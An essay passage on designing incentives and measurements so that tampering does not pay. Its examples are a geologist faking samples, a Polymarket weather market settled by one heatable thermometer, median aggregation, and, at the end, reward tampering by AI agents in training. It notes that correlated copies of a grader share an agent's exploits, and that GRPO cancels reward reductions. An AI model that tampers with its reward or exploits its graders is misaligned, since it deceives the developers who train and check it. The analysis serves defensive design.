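A smaller stake can also remove the incentive to do honest work. The geologist will buy her survey only if a correct call pays at least about 0.67. At that payment, she keeps 0.33 on average after paying for the survey. If she skips the survey and puts ore in the drill sample, she gets 0.67 minus the cost of the fraud. The company can't lower the payment without losing the survey, so it has to make the fraud cost her more than 0.33.

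Polymarket responded to the suspicious temperature readings by switching to the station at Le Bourget, another Paris airport. The market still depends on a single thermometer, which someone could heat. If Polymarket used five stations instead and someone heated one of them by 5°C, the average would rise by 1°C, which could be enough to change the result. The median could rise no higher than the original reading just above it, so the attacker would usually have to heat three stations to raise the median by several degrees.

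Combining several instruments works only if they are independent. The settlement price for the Bitcoin contract already combined data from many exchanges using medians. But when the price on one exchange rises, traders buy on the others to profit from the difference, so pushing up the price on Binance can raise it on all of them. Scoring an AI agent with several copies of the same grader has a similar weakness, because an answer that gets an undeserved high score from one copy will probably get one from the others.

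Reducing the rewards may do nothing to discourage tampering in AI training. GRPO would cancel the reduction, just as it would cancel a large multiplier, so tampering that doubles an agent's reward is worth just as much when all the rewards are a tenth as large. If the developer instead raises the reward to outweigh an agent's other preferences, as Bergemann and colleagues propose, an agent that cares about the size of its reward has more to gain from tampering. Developers therefore have to rely mainly on independent checks and on isolation, which failed in July.
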